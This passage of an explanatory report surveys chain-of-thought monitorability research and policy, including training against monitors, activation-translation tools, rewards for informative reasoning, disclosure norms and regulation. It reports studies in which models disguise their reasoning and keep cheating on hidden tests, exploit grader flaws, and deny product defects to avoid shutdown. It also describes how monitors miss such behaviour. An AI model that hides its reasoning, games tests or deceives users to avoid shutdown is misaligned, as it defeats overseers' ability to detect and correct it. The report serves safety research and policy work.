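- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

This limits what developers could gain by rejecting an architecture. Doing so could still slow the decline, since OpenAI's November study found that architecture also plays some part in it.

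Pachocki's first reason also applies to design choices outside the architecture. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, so they could not check the model's working. Pachocki says the company did this to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning, for example to make it presentable.

If that account is right, monitoring shaped a commercial product. However, Pachocki also gives a secondary reason for hiding the reasoning: to stop competitors from training their own models on it. That reason alone might have been enough for OpenAI to hide it, which weakens the example.

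### Training a model against its monitor

Making monitorability a target could also destroy its value as a measure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward a model only for its final result, not for its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If the reward also depends on what a monitor finds in the reasoning, the model has an incentive to keep them out of its reasoning too.

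In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce a model that still misbehaves but whose reasoning no longer reveals it. They proposed training against monitors that see only the model's output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail too. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

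In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems with two visible tests and a third, hidden one. The model could cheat by writing code that worked only for the visible tests. It earned rewards when it passed those tests and when a monitor that read its reasoning judged that it was not cheating. The model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, but then it learned to disguise its reasoning and went back to cheating.

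In two other tasks, the reasoning became misleading even though the monitor played no part in training. One task accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the other accepted any valid statement in the proof language Lean, even a trivial one, as a translation of a theorem. The models wrote plausible reasoning and then exploited the flaw. The models were small, and the researchers had shown them how to cheat in the programming task and hinted at the trick in the mathematics task. Still, the results suggest that keeping monitors out of training does not guarantee honest reasoning.

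Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training and use them as independent checks. A limit on architecture has an advantage here because a model cannot learn to change its own number of layers. The model's developers could still exploit a loophole, for instance by moving hidden reasoning into communication between agents, which adds little to the calculated depth.

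### Translating a model's activations

Developers could also leave the architecture as it is and build better tools for reading it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method, introduced in May, for translating a model's activations into ordinary text. It uses three copies of the model:

1. The first is the model under study, which the researchers leave unchanged.
2. The second receives an activation from the first and writes an explanation of it.
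3. The third receives only that explanation and tries to reconstruct the original activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. A close reconstruction would be difficult if the explanation left out important information. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the explanations showed that it had planned to end with "rabbit" before it reached that word.

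The method also uncovered suspicions that Claude had not written down. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude thought it was being tested. The figure was 26 per cent of problems on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but under 1 per cent in real conversations. This contrast is some evidence that the tool does not produce these signs at random.

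Anthropic also ran an auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An AI auditor with the new tool identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data that had caused it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts, so the method could not yet replace readable reasoning in a safety case.

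The explanations can also be false. One described phrases about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Researchers can catch an error like that by reading the text, but they cannot check a statement about the model's reasoning the same way. A good reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true either, because the two trained copies might learn to pass information through wording that misleads a human reader. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

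The tool currently takes too much compute to run continuously because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it explains. At 300 tokens per explanation, covering one activation for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic has used the method in pre-release audits of its models, where investigators can choose which passages to examine.

To save effort, OpenAI's new monitoring system runs simple detectors on the model's activations at every token and passes only suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. Simple detectors could also be used to decide which activations are worth translating into words. In principle, these tools do not require a particular architecture, but they might work less well on a model that reasons at length in its activations, since its internal concepts could be harder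 to put into words.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another approach is to train models so that their written reasoning reveals more. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one.

The model answers the same prompt several times, each time writing some reasoning z and then an output o. The method compares how probable each output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning texts written for that prompt:

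reward = [log p(o after its own z) − log (average p(o) over all the z)] / length of o

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one produces a one-token answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning provided no information about which answer the model would give.

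The training also concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so the model cannot do well just by improving texts that are already clear. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model might learn a private code in which ordinary words had new meanings.

The team tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56 per cent of the monitorability the model had lost, as scored by an AI judge, while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length.

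The other two models had learned to hide misbehaviour. The first cheated on programming tests. The second, a customer-support model, denied product defects. It had learned from documents about a monitor that it might be shut down if its reasoning revealed that it was concealing them. The last column of the table shows the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

| Model | Misbehaved | Share of this the monitor caught | Misbehaved undetected |
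|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | About 85% |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | About 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | About 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | About 2% |

Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. In the programming case, the model mostly switched to reasoning that led to honest code. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating, though it rarely flagged honest code.

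The programming model's reasoning became more than four times as long, which raises the price of each answer. Length alone does not explain the result, because a model trained just to write more reached about the same length and the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of its cheating. On three sets of harmful requests, another model's reasoning became slightly shorter and a better predictor of whether the answer would be safe.

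The method has not yet faced a demanding test. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and the researchers do not know whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt at evasion. Applying the method to agents that take many steps would also be expensive. The method needs a written chain of thought, so it could not help monitor a model that did most of its reasoning without writing it out.

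Models might also learn to exploit the reward. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told a model that its grader rewarded reasoning from which the answer could be predicted. The share of reasoning texts that copied the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 per cent. The rate of deliberate exploitation, as assessed by an AI judge, rose only from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Anwar and colleagues train the reasoning directly, which conflicts with some of the advice on preserving monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to avoid training the chain of thought for any purpose except better outputs and actions, and Taylor and colleagues want developers to keep the most fragile sources of evidence out of training. Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that a complete ban on training the reasoning could exclude a useful remedy, but a developer who used it would need a separate way to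 check that the reasoning was still honest. The experts the UK institute interviewed disagreed about whether the effects of such training would carry over to real use.

### Norms and disclosure

The Forum's January 2026 brief is the nearest thing to an industry position. Besides its advice on architecture and training, it recommends publishing monitorability evaluations and using the scores to guide design. For example, it suggests a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

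The brief's recommendations on architecture and on training the reasoning both begin with "all else equal", and it adds that other considerations may override them. A company is unlikely to consider a new architecture unless it expects some benefit, so all else will seldom be equal. The company could therefore adopt an opaque design without clearly breaking the norm, and the brief does not provide for anyone to check.

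In September, Redwood Research asked companies for three kinds of disclosure:

- They should regularly report how much latent reasoning or communication their architectures allow, for example by giving their opaque serial depth.
- They should publish their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments.
- They should publish a policy on architectures that could increase latent reasoning, including how they weigh performance against monitorability.

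The requests cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators may not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. It also proposes stress tests in which researchers train a model to complete a harmful side task without its monitor noticing.

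OpenAI has provided some of this information, including monitorability results and a rough comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's. But OpenAI made the comparison itself and did not explain its method. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps the monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

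### Binding rules

Delaney and colleagues describe three levels of coordination: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Voluntary agreements might be enough if the monitorability tax is small. If it is large, a country that acted alone could push development abroad. They advise governments to start building the means of verification now, because verification would be useful at any level of coordination. Governments could also use their spending, for instance by buying only models that pass a monitorability test.

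In the European Union, companies that follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI file a report on each of their most advanced models with the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. According to Constantin, the code turns the monitorability reporting that researchers requested in 2025 into a regulatory filing. A filing gives the regulator information but does not by itself forbid an architecture.

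A direct ceiling on opaque serial depth would be more restrictive. Suppose a regulator set the ceiling at 50,000 steps by Redwood's method, about three times the depth of the deepest open model in Redwood's survey. At the recent growth rate of 22 per cent a year, ordinary models would take more than five years to reach it. The 60-layer model in the earlier example, which takes 1,000 latent steps, would exceed it a hundredfold. An auditor could calculate a model's depth before training began.

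Such a ceiling would allow moderate looping, and it would not stop the decline in monitorability that comes from greater capability. It might also need exceptions for harmless calculations that raise the figure. It would be useful mainly for preventing a sudden move to very long latent reasoning.

Pachocki favours mandatory "safety bars" that a developer would have to meet before scaling its models further, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. These would steer design indirectly, since a company could choose any architecture that let it produce the required evidence. OpenAI has also said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that it did not explain how it would define the limit.

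| Instrument | Who would verify it | What it would restrict | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's norms | No outside body | Nothing binding | Issued by the companies' own industry body |
| Redwood's disclosure requests | Outside evaluators | Secrecy, but no particular design | OpenAI has published some of the information |
| Delaney and colleagues' policy options | Depends on the level of coordination | Possibly architectures without readable reasoning | Still a proposal |
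| EU model reports | The AI Office | No particular architecture | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code |
| Ceiling on depth | An auditor with access to the design | Long latent reasoning | OpenAI has described Astra's depth but not promised a ceiling |

Disclosure seems the most sensible first step, because it would help show how large the monitorability tax is without excluding designs that turn out to be readable. A high ceiling on depth could be added with little effect on current models. A low ceiling would be hard to justify while researchers still disagree about how much architecture contributes to the problem.

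### State laws and antitrust

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves the choice of architecture to developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. A company that named chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard in its framework would have to publish and justify any material change to that framework. The law could therefore make it more awkward to abandon readable reasoning, but only for a company that had chosen to rely on it. New York's RAISE Act also leaves that choice to developers and focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

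An agreement between companies not to use a cheaper architecture could violate American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from unreasonably restricting trade, because it could keep prices higher for customers. Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

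Companies would run less antitrust risk if each published its own policy and remained free to change it, as Redwood's third request would allow. They could also help set technical standards through an open process, as long as it did not become a cover for limiting competition. But these looser arrangements do less to reassure a company that its rivals will accept the same loss. A law that set one limit for every developer would give that reassurance and largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement.
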